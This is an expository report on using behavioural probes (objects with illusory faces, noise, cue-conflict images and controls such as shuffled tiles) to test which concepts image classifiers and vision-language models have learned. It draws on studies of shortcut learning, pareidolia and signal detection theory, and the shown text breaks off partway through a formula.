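# Testing what a neural network has learned with illusory faces, minimal images and other perception probes

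## What it means for a learned concept to match the intended one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cow" or "face". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which get their labelling rule from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network labels a collection of examples correctly. The intended concept is the category the classifier's builders have in mind. Human judgement sets its boundaries, so a picture counts as a cow picture if people would call it one. The learned concept is the rule the trained network uses to assign the label "cow", including how it labels pictures unlike the training examples. The two can differ for a long time before anyone notices, because a network can label ordinary photographs correctly while responding to something other than the cow.

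Psychologists and biologists cannot directly observe the rules that people and animals use to recognise things, so they sometimes present odd stimuli (objects that look like faces, pure noise, fragments of pictures, caricatures) and record the response. Researchers now do the same with neural networks, whose rules are similarly hidden. A behavioural probe is an input chosen so that the network's output distinguishes between hypotheses about the concept the network has learned.

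### Why correct labels leave the rule open

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the final outputs are scores, one for each label. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the developers test the network on images that they held back from the collection used for training.

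Suppose an image collection contains 1,000 photographs of cows, all standing on grass, and 1,000 photographs of other things, with no grass in view. The rules "output *cow* if there is a cow-shaped object" and "output *cow* if the background is green" both label all 2,000 correctly, so they have the same loss. They also both pass the test, because the held-out test images come from the same collection. The rules give different labels to a cow on a beach, which only the shape rule labels "cow", and to an empty meadow, which only the background rule labels "cow".

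If all errors count equally, the best classifier assigns to each image $x$ the label $\arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x)$, the most probable label given that image. But Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that this determines the classifier's output only for images that have some probability of appearing in the data. If cows on beaches never appear, a classifier can output anything for them and still be optimal. A real network's output for such images depends on its design, its initial weights and the details of its training.

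*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on test images like the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. The paper gives an example using drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell them apart equally well by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut because its design treats all positions in the image alike, so the outcome depended on the architecture as well as the data.

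The cow example is also real. Geirhos and colleagues take it from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of how well recognition carries over to new places. A pasture scene received the label "cow" with a score of 0.99, but cows on a beach were recognized much less well. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than others.

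Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found that even state-of-the-art ones frequently relied on spurious correlations. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained in the ordinary way still often attend to the background when they classify birds, and that adding language to the training reduced the effect.

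### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a network "recognises cows" may mean that it gives the same labels as people on ordinary images, that it gives the same labels as people on all images, or that it uses the same features as people. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents and can use.)

A rule can agree with people on ordinary images and still disagree with them on others. The background rule, for example, agrees with people on every photograph in the collection but fails when the setting is a beach.

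Agreement on all images does not imply shared features either. For example, two networks could label black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels as "mostly white" or not. One counts the white pixels and outputs "yes" if there are more than 50. The other counts the black pixels and outputs "yes" if there are fewer than 50. They give the same answer on every image but compute different quantities. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it matters for predicting what happens after part of a network is damaged or after further training.

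A network that recognises objects as well as people do may not use the same features. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "same strategy assumption" for the natural inference that it does, for example that it goes by shape because people do. To guard against this assumption, they adapt a maxim from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones would explain the behaviour. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

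### The reasoning behind a probe

An experimenter who shows a network a cow on a beach is relying on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival hypotheses about the learned concept predict different answers to this unusual input.
2. The experimenter knows what people answer to it.
3. Therefore the network's answer favours one hypothesis over its rivals, and tells the experimenter whether that hypothesis is the one that fits the intended concept.

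A result favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network using cow shape would miss a cow on a beach 5% of the time and a network using green backgrounds would miss it 90% of the time. A miss is then 18 times as probable under the background hypothesis, so someone who began with even odds should, after seeing a miss, hold odds of 18 to 1 for that hypothesis. If a miss were equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio would be 1 and the test could not distinguish them.

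The argument only ranks the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned a maze apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls, a surprising feat for an animal with poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. (A later section takes up the formal limits of this kind of inference.)

For the stimuli in the rest of this report, it is hard to say which answer would match the intended concept, though the reasons differ. People shown an illusory face, such as the "face" on an electrical socket, will readily agree both that the socket looks like a face and that no face is there, so a network's output of "face" can count as a mistake or as a human-like response, depending on the question. Pure noise has no correct answer, so Geirhos and colleagues exclude it from what they consider good tests of generalisation. Experiments that use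 noise have to extract their information from the pattern of many answers. For small fragments of a photograph, people's answers have to be measured in an experiment, since nobody can guess reliably how small a fragment people will still recognise.

Fooling images are images that a network labels with high confidence but people clearly cannot recognise. They are so unlike photographs that a hypothesis such as "the network goes by shape" may not predict a definite response to them. Caricatures can also be a poor test, because exaggerating a face can strengthen both the intended features and a shortcut, in which case we would expect a stronger response whichever the network uses. Images that set shape against texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, are designed so that two hypotheses predict different responses. They separate those two hypotheses well but are much less informative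 about a network that uses some third cue.

### What errors add

Every rule that fits the training data predicts correct answers on ordinary images, so another correct answer on such an image does little to show which rule the network learned. A correct answer on a cow on a beach counts against a rule based on the background, but it doesn't distinguish between rules that use different parts of the cow, such as its outline, hide or horns. An error often gives more specific evidence. If the network labels an empty meadow "cow", for example, that suggests it relies on the meadow.

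Interpreting a network's errors properly requires counting both hits and false alarms. A hit is a "present" answer when the thing asked about is present, and a false alarm is a "present" answer when it is absent. Suppose two networks each answer "cow" for 95 of 100 pictures with a cow, but the first also answers "cow" for 5 of 100 pictures without one, and the second does so for 90. Their hit rates are identical, but the second network barely distinguishes pictures with a cow from pictures without one. It has a strong response bias, which is a tendency to give one answer whatever the input shows.

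Response bias and shortcuts both produce false alarms, but in different settings. A network biased towards answering "cow" gives false alarms on meadows and car parks alike, while one that relies on grass gives them mainly on meadows. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the baseline model reported an absent object in 61.2% of images that showed only a background, 64.8% of images from which the object had been edited out, and 56.0% of images that kept only an associated cue. Further training against such associations reduced the rates to between roughly 12% and 23%. High false-alarm rates in suggestive settings fit a context shortcut, but a general bias towards answering "yes" would also raise them. Distinguishing the two requires comparing these rates with the rate in settings unrelated to the object.

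### Gull chicks and cardboard heads

Biologists used behavioural probes long before image classifiers existed, and the best known are those of the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, even when the animal's senses register the rest. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with red bellies far more intensely than accurate models without red. Robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

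A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck presented newly hatched chicks with model heads, each slightly altered, and counted pecks. As Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts, the strongest response went to something that hardly resembles a gull: a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip. In the nest a rule such as "peck at long, thin, red things with contrasting marks" works well enough, since the parent's bill is usually the thing that fits. The rod plays the part of the beach cow, except that it reveals the rule by drawing too strong a response instead of too weak a one. (The chick's rule is innate at first and experience soon modifies it, so the parallel with training is loose.)

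Why the rod works is still unknown, more than half a century later. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it resembled the parent's bill seen from below. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside and found little support. She found some evidence that the rod works because chicks prefer worm-like food, but could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system. Her review also notes that chicks gave their peeping calls to realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Relying on pecks alone could therefore mislead, because they would suggest that chicks treat the rod as a super-parent, while the calls suggest that they may treat it as food.

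*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that chicks in the original patch-colour experiment pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen had shown the red model more often than the others, later decided that this had distorted the result, and adjusted his figures. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original proportions, red again did not draw the most pecks, but it did when they showed all models equally often. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, but he never ran the experiment that he later described. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate, reproduces the summary of a companion essay on how Tinbergen's successive accounts drifted away from the data. A network with fixed weights does not habituate to repeated test images, but researchers may still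 be tempted to tidy their results.

### Testing for a concept directly

Pecks and labels are both outputs. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ask what more a network would have to do to count as having a concept, and take their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They made 18 artificial classes with invented names by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge, so that a "dax", for example, consists of smooth ovals in a horizontal row. They then put five networks through four tests:

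- **Grounding.** The label should change when, and only when, a defining property of the image changes. This is a behavioural probe, run on pairs of images that are alike in everything else.
- **Types.** A simple detector trained to find "vertical" in the network's internal activity for some classes should also find it in classes that the detector has never met.
- **Modularity.** Erasing "horizontal" from the internal activity for a dax should leave "oval" and "smooth" detectable.
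- **Causation.** After that erasure, the network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout.

The networks got about 98% correct on grounding. When each class had a particular colour in 99% of the training data, networks with earlier training on other images still scored 75% on test images that broke this link, compared with 5.6% for guessing. These networks relied partly on colour, but they may still have had the concept. Lovering and Pavlick note that a system with explicit symbols for shape and layout could also learn that red things are usually daxes and make the same errors. People matched the official labels only 63% of the time, largely because they had trouble seeing which edges were fuzzy, so a viewer can plausibly use the right features and still give the wrong labels.

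The networks also largely passed the tests for types and modularity. All of them failed the test for causation, because they still distinguished layouts far better than chance after layout was erased. The detectors had found layout in the networks' internal activity, but the labels evidently depended on something else there, perhaps a separate representation of the whole combination. Alternatively, the erasure may have been incomplete, since the method removed only information that a linear detector can read. Lovering and Pavlick say they cannot tell whether the flaw is in the network's representation or in the tool.

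## Illusory faces in objects: whether networks respond to them, and why

Pareidolia is perceiving a meaningful pattern in an object or in noise that does not contain one. Faces are the best-known case, and people see them in electrical sockets, clouds, burnt toast and the fronts of cars. Illusory faces are useful probes because they separate features that always occur together in a photograph of a person. A socket has roughly the layout of a face but no skin, hair or eyes, so a network that relies on layout should respond to it, unlike one that relies on skin.

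### The human response

Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, collected 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces. They paired each with a photograph of the same kind of object, as similar as possible but without a face, and added 32 photographs of real human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture on a scale from 0 to 10. Real faces averaged 9.96, illusory faces 6.27 and the matched objects 0.70.

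Wardle and colleagues wanted to decide between two explanations of the illusion. Either a fast face detector in the brain reacts by mistake to a face-like arrangement, or the viewer takes in the object first and then reinterprets its parts as eyes and a mouth, which should take longer. They measured the timing with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity many times a second. The 22 participants were asked only to judge whether each picture tilted left or right, not to look for faces.

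A simple classifier learned to tell from the recordings which kind of picture a person was viewing. Its accuracy at separating illusory faces from matched objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, at the same time as its first peak for separating real faces from objects. This favours the fast account. Real faces produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not. By then, the brain responded to illusory faces much as it did to ordinary objects.

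Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed the same recordings and measured how much illusory faces resembled real faces and how much they resembled objects, holding the other resemblance constant each time. The resemblance to real faces peaked at 165 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.08, and the resemblance to objects peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. From 130 milliseconds onwards, illusory faces resembled objects more than they resembled real faces, so "first a face, then an object" is too strong a description. The early stage is a shift towards faces, in that a socket with a "face" produces a more face-like response than a socket without one.

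Wardle and colleagues point out that people go on seeing an illusory face after the first quarter of a second, and that the object keeps a dual identity as both face and thing. The review *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* describes a consensus that people who experience pareidolia know that what they see is not real.

Two other lines of evidence fit the fast account. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* reports an advantage at the edge of the visual field, whereas people should need to look straight at the object if the illusion required active interpretation. According to *Face pareidolia in the brain*, human infants, rhesus monkeys, domestic chicks and tortoise hatchlings prefer face-like patterns to scrambled or upside-down ones. However, the mechanism probably involves more than a one-way detector,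 because Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, found signals passing both forwards and backwards between brain regions during the illusion.

### Face detectors and five thousand illusory faces

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, tested face detectors on the same kind of picture. These networks draw a box around each face in an image and give each box a confidence score. Earlier studies had typically used 20 or 30 pictures. Hamilton and colleagues searched a huge collection of web images with phrases such as "accidental faces" and, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, sifted about 20,000 candidates. They removed any picture with a real human or animal face and ended up with 5,000 pictures, which they called Faces in Things. Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, drew all the boxes and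 answered questions about each face. She judged 53% of the faces to be intentional and 47% accidental.

Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions of RetinaFace, a detector that was at or near the top of the standard test for finding human faces in photographs. One version was built on a small network, MobileNet, and the other on a larger one, ResNet50. They trained copies of each a little further on different kinds of face, then scored them on illusory faces held back from training.

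The score was average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that mark a target, here an illusory face. As the confidence threshold drops, the detector finds more targets but also draws more wrong boxes. Average precision averages the precision over this range. A score of 100% would mean the detector gave every target a higher confidence than any wrong box.

| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
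|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained only on human faces mostly did not respond to the pictures of illusory faces. Training on more human faces made little difference, so a lack of training alone did not explain the failure. Hamilton and colleagues also tried training on corrupted photographs of people. Blur, random noise, fog and a filter that keeps edges while discouraging reliance on texture each helped slightly, but most other corruptions did not. Training on photographs of animal faces from 334 species helped far more than any of these.

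Training on animal faces improved illusory-face detection in both ResNet50 and MobileNet, but by different amounts. It raised ResNet50's score more than fourfold and closed half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces (11.8 of 23.5 percentage points). It raised MobileNet's score by a factor of 1.7 and closed 29% of the gap (6.9 of 24.1 points). Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces roughly double performance and close about half the gap, but the figure of half fits only ResNet50, the larger network.

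They attribute the illusion to a broader concept of a face. A detector that must find owls, frogs and horses as well as humans has to allow much more variation in proportions and colouring than one that finds only human faces, so it will also classify some sockets as faces. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that human pareidolia may have a similar origin, since our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as each other. Consistent with this, observers in *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* picked out illusory faces in patterned images and described 44% of them as mammals, 21% as human and 16% as monsters.

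Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a detector that had only become more likely to label anything a face would not score higher. Animal training must therefore have changed which things the detector ranks as face-like. But the annotator thought that 21% of the illusory faces looked like animals. If the improvement came mainly from those, the detector may have learned "animal face" as a second category rather than a broader concept that covers both human and animal faces. Breaking down the scores by what each illusory face resembles would help to settle this.

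Networks do not seem to need training on animal faces to respond to illusory ones. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on photographs of objects, with all human faces blurred, and retrained only the last layer to answer "face" or "object". The networks then labelled 13% to 20% of illusory faces "face", compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. The training photographs included animals, so they repeated the experiment with a smaller collection, once with animal pictures and once without. With animals, all five networks labelled illusory faces "face" more often than ordinary objects, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Without animals, the difference was 2 to 11 points and was statistically significant in three of the five networks.

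This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because the networks were poor at the basic task. Without animals in their training, they labelled 24% to 41% of ordinary objects "face". The ordinary objects also came from a different collection and, unlike those in Wardle and colleagues' set, were not matched to the illusory faces, so other differences between the collections may have contributed to the result. Still, animal faces seem to strengthen the response without being its only source. Pietro Perona, a vision scientist who took no part in Hamilton and colleagues' work, similarly told MIT that learning from examples, including animal faces, goes only halfway to explaining the illusion.

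### How often a face turns up by chance

A tolerant face concept may not fully explain illusory faces, because people don't see them in every textured surface. Hamilton and colleagues offer two small mathematical models of why they don't. Both predict that illusory faces are most common in images of intermediate complexity.

The simpler model assumes that a face has four parts (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region. In a random texture, lookalikes for each part appear independently, at an average rate of $L$ per region. The number of lookalikes for a given part in a region then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding $n$ of them is $L^n e^{-L}/n!$. The chance of finding none is $e^{-L}$, and the chance of finding exactly one is $Le^{-L}$.

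For the texture to pass as a face, each region must contain exactly one instance of the correct part and none of the three wrong ones. The chance of this in one region is

$$Le^{-L} \times (e^{-L})^3 = Le^{-4L},$$

and the chance that it happens in all four regions is

$$P(\text{face}) = (Le^{-4L})^4 = L^4 e^{-16L}.$$

Hamilton and colleagues plot this formula, but their general version, for $M$ parts, appears to contain a slip. Its term for each region, $Le^{-(M-1)L}$, accounts for the absence of wrong parts but omits the factor $e^{-L}$ for having exactly one correct part. With four parts it would give $L^4e^{-12L}$. The general formula should be $L^M e^{-M^2L}$.

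To find the peak, take the logarithm, $4\ln L - 16L$, and set its slope to zero. This gives $4/L = 16$, so $L = 1/4$. There are four kinds of part, so at this rate a region contains one part of some kind on average, which is just the number that a face needs. The chance of a face is then about 1 in 14,000. At $L = 1/20$ it falls to about 1 in 360,000, because the parts are usually missing. At $L = 1$ it falls to about 1 in 9 million, because wrong parts nearly always spoil the arrangement. (These figures are for one possible position of a face, and a real texture offers many.)

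The other model matches the whole image against a template. It treats a random image as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a random strength. A face appears when every strength is close to its value in the template. Images made only of coarse patterns cannot form a convincing face. Images with very many fine patterns are unlikely to form one, because too many strengths would have to match the template at once.

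Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction by generating random noise and filtering out the fine detail to varying degrees. A narrow filter leaves soft blobs, and a wide one leaves something like television static. Fourteen people each viewed 90 such images three times, at nine filter widths, and counted the faces in each, from zero to nine. They were told that there were no correct answers and that animal faces counted too. The average count peaked at a filter width of 16, and every participant's count peaked at or near that width, including those who reported few faces overall.

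A general willingness to report faces, even in pure noise that contains none, would not explain the peak. Because the images came in random order, it would have raised the count at every width. The participants also don't seem to have given up on the finest noise, since they spent nearly as long on it as on the images where they reported the most faces.

The fine-tuned detectors showed a similar peak when Hamilton and colleagues gave them 5,000 noise images and counted the boxes with a confidence above 10%. This is a real likeness between people and networks, but not a very informative one. The models predict that a peak exists without saying where it should fall, because nothing converts $L$ into a filter width. And the Viola-Jones detector, a much older program that looks for simple patterns of light and dark, peaked as well. Almost any system that needs several parts in the right places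 should behave this way, so the peak says little about which parts a given network needs. A later section describes how researchers use noise to recover the pattern itself. (The word "pareidolia" has also acquired another use, in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, where Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) apply it to smooth patterns that some image networks impose on any white noise, with no faces involved.)

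### Five training histories compared with the brain

Unlike Hamilton and colleagues, who varied the pictures a detector learned from, Gupta and Dobs varied the task. They hypothesized that the illusion arises in a visual system that has become good at both sorting objects into categories and telling individual faces apart. They used five convolutional neural networks (CNNs), all with the standard VGG16 design and none trained on illusory faces. One had learned both tasks, with 1,714 people to identify and 423 kinds of object to sort. The others had learned either one task alone or one task plus a cruder version of the other, in which all faces or all objects shared a single label.

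Networks and brains are hard to compare directly because their parts do not correspond, so Gupta and Dobs compared patterns of similarity. They showed each network Wardle and colleagues' 96 pictures and made a table of how much the activity in its second-to-last layer differed between every pair. Wardle and colleagues' recordings provided the same kind of table for the brain at each moment. The correlation between the two tables measures how closely the pattern of similarity in the network matches the one in the brain.

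Gupta and Dobs made occlusion maps to see which parts of an illusory face supported the answer "face". They retrained the final layers of each network to choose between "face" and "object", then covered one small patch of the image at a time and recorded how the scores changed. A patch supported "face" if covering it lowered the "face" score. They then calculated what share of the eye-like area and of the mouth-like area supported "face".

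| Training | Best correlation with the brain | Share of eye area supporting "face" | Share of mouth area supporting "face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face identity and object categories | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Object categories only | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Object categories, with one "face" label | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Face identity, with one "object" label | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Face identity only | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

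The correlations contradicted the hypothesis. The three networks that had learned object categories fitted the brain recordings better than the two that had not, but also learning to identify faces did not improve the fit. The network that had never received any face labels did as well as the network trained on both tasks.

These correlations cover all 96 pictures, so they also reflect how the networks treat real faces and ordinary objects. Gupta and Dobs therefore estimated how much of the fit came specifically from illusory faces resembling real ones. This resemblance accounted for the most variance in the network trained on both tasks, at 0.21%, but the network trained only on object categories was close behind at 0.18%. The resemblance of illusory faces to objects accounted for up to 1.5%. Gupta and Dobs urge caution about these figures.

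The occlusion maps provide the best support for the hypothesis. Only in the network trained on both tasks did the eye-like and mouth-like parts both clearly favour "face" over "object". The networks differed mostly in their reliance on the eyes. Three of the other four relied on the mouth nearly as much, and only the network trained purely on face identity showed no preference for either part. The maps are based on 32 pictures and one network for each kind of training, and they count any patch that supports "face", however weakly. They also show which parts raise the "face" score, not whether the network would label the picture a face.

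Gupta and Dobs also evened out differences between the pictures in simple properties such as brightness and contrast. The resemblance between illusory and real faces then dropped substantially in all five networks, while the resemblance between illusory faces and objects did not. Much of the networks' apparent response to faces may therefore have been a response to light and dark. The human illusion may begin similarly, since Wardle and colleagues found that simple models of visual features matched the brain recordings slightly earlier than people's face ratings did.

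Gupta and Dobs take a network's reliance on eyes as a sign that it perceives illusory faces as people do, citing earlier work in which the eyes mattered most to human viewers. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Sharma and colleagues recorded from face-selective sites in the brains of eight macaques and found that these sites responded more to illusory faces than to matched objects. The "eye" parts drove most of this response, even in isolation, and the response persisted when the pictures were cut into quarters and shuffled. Human ratings of how face-like a picture looked depended mainly on the whole arrangement, and the eye parts could not explain them. At individual face-selective sites, the ratings explained only about 0% to 2% of the variation in response.

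An occlusion map cannot show whether a network relies on eye-like parts or on their arrangement. Covering an "eye" removes a part and also disrupts the arrangement, so the "face" score should fall in either case. A network could produce the expected map even if it responds to a round dark spot anywhere in the image.

### What it means when a network does not respond

Hamilton and colleagues describe the difference between people and detectors as a gap, which it is for someone studying human vision, but it may be an advantage if the goal is to detect human faces. A socket is not a human face, so the detector that draws no box around it is correct, as a person would recognize on reflection. The detector trained further on illusory faces has learned to raise false alarms. Hamilton and colleagues list reducing false alarms among the possible uses of their data.

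A person can notice that a socket looks like a face and still know that no face is there. A face detector with a single confidence score can't report both, and it is trained to report whether a face is actually present. A person's first impression is therefore the wrong standard for judging the detector, although it would be a reasonable one for a system that has to describe pictures to people or predict what they will notice.

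It may also be wrong to think of the human response as a malfunction. Suppose that a viewer should react to a possible face whenever the expected cost of ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of a needless reaction. If $p$ is the probability that a face is really there, $C_m$ the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, the viewer should react when $pC_m > (1-p)C_f$, or

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

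If missing a predator were 99 times as harmful as a needless alarm (an invented figure), it would be best to react to anything with more than a 1% chance of being a face. Even a viewer with a perfectly accurate concept of a face would then have many false alarms. Wardle and colleagues interpret the early brain response in roughly this way, as a detector that favors sensitivity over selectivity, with later processing correcting its mistakes.

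The illusion could come from a broad concept of a face or a low threshold for detecting one, and people may well have both. In the networks, the evidence favors the broad concept. Hamilton and colleagues found that ordinary detectors did badly on illusory faces even with a relaxed threshold, and that training on animal faces improved a score that changing the threshold alone could not have improved.

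If a detector does not respond to an illusory face, that does not show it has learned the intended concept. A detector that requires the detailed structure of a human face will not respond to a socket that resembles a face, but neither will one that looks only for skin. The missing response is about equally probable under both hypotheses, so it hardly favours either. To tell the two detectors apart, an experimenter would need real faces that lack the suspected cue, such as those of people in heavy face paint. Only the first should detect these.

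When a network does answer "face", it may be responding to the arrangement of the parts, or it may give that answer for any close-up of an object. To distinguish between these explanations, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compares newer models' answers on illusory faces with their answers on parts of the same photographs that lack the face-like arrangement. The next section describes this method.

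## Controls that separate seeing a face from answering "face"

A model that answers "human" to a picture of a socket may be responding to the face-like arrangement or to the wording of the question, or it may give that answer whatever the picture shows. The experimenter has to change the picture or the question and see which changes affect the answer.

### Removing the face from the picture

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders used controls like these to test six models. They cropped 400 illusory faces from Hamilton and colleagues' Faces in Things collection, choosing ones annotated as resembling something other than a human. They then made three controls from each photograph: a square of background from elsewhere in the scene, a copy of the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch in the region's average colour.

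The six models had to put every image into one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM) answer in words. Two are versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with texts. They compare the image with a text for each category and pick the category whose text is closest. The sixth is a vision transformer (ViT) that receives no text and picks the category whose annotated examples the image most resembles.

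Chen and colleagues define selectivity as a difference between two rates,

$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{region}} - p_c,$$

where $p_{\text{region}}$ is the share of "human" answers on the face-like regions and $p_c$ is the share on control $c$. The table gives the shares, in percent, under their main wording, "Defined", which describes each category as a kind of face ("a human face", "an animal face") and "other" as "none of the above".

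| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | – |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | – |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL would be hard to tell apart without the controls, because both answered "human" for about half of the face-like regions and for every real face. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell by more than half after shuffling and to zero on plain colour patches, so its answer depended largely on something that shuffling destroys. Qwen2-VL's rate rose slightly after shuffling and reached 100% on plain colour patches.

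When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of those patches, it described a person every time, usually standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when there was no image. Without an image, it also kept choosing "human" after they moved that word to the end of the list, so the word's position did not explain the choice.

The images still affected Qwen2-VL's answers. Across the whole collection, the model answered "human" for 75% of the faces that annotators had read as human-like and 51% of the others. This fits a default answer of "human" that the contents of an image can change, and a plain patch contains nothing to change it.

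The two CLIP models answered "human" most often after shuffling, and the smaller one did so more often for shuffled sockets than for photographs of real people. SmolVLM labelled most of the face-like regions "other", but almost all of its few "human" answers were for intact regions. The ViT answered "human" slightly more often for backgrounds and shuffled tiles than for the face-like regions. It could still be sensitive to illusory faces, because selectivity here counts only "human" answers. The ViT labelled most regions "cartoon" or "alien", and those answers could depend on the arrangement even if its "human" answers do not.

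### Changing only the question

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with other descriptions of the same five categories. One set used only the category names. Another added that the image might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. For CLIP, they also tried four texts per category, with "other" described in concrete terms such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". The next table shows selectivity against shuffled tiles, in percentage points.

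| Model | Names only | Kinds of face | Widened to face-like patterns | Four texts per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +5.2 | +34.0 | −3.8 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | −2.0 | −7.8 | −18.2 | – |
| SmolVLM | +3.8 | +4.5 | +5.5 | – |
| CLIP, smaller | −18.8 | −67.2 | −67.0 | +14.2 |
| CLIP, larger | −9.0 | −43.0 | −65.0 | +15.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" clearly more often for the face-like regions than for the controls under only one of the three wordings. With names alone, it answered "human" for 11.0% of regions, more than for shuffled tiles but less than for backgrounds (16.8%). With the widened wording, it answered "human" for 96.2% of regions and for practically every control. Some of this rise may be legitimate, since a socket can contain a human-like pattern without containing a human face, but a plain grey patch contains no human-like pattern.

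CLIP changed in the opposite direction. It always returns the closest text, however poor the match, and no image can resemble "none of the above". Once "other" had concrete descriptions, the smaller CLIP assigned 62% of shuffled regions to it, up from 0.5%. The images and the network were the same, and the rate of "human" answers on the controls fell because a better alternative was available.

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

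Measuring selectivity as a difference between two rates limits the score of a model that rarely answers "human". SmolVLM gave that answer for only 4.8% of regions, so its selectivity could not exceed 4.8 points however well it distinguished them from the controls. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no answers, gives a measure without this ceiling.

The theory assumes that each image produces some amount of evidence for "human" and that the viewer gives that answer when the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. A low criterion amounts to a response bias towards "human". Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from face-like regions and the average evidence from controls. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with the same spread, this distance, in standard deviations, is

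$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the rate of "human" answers on regions, $F$ is the rate on the control, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. So $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The criterion is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

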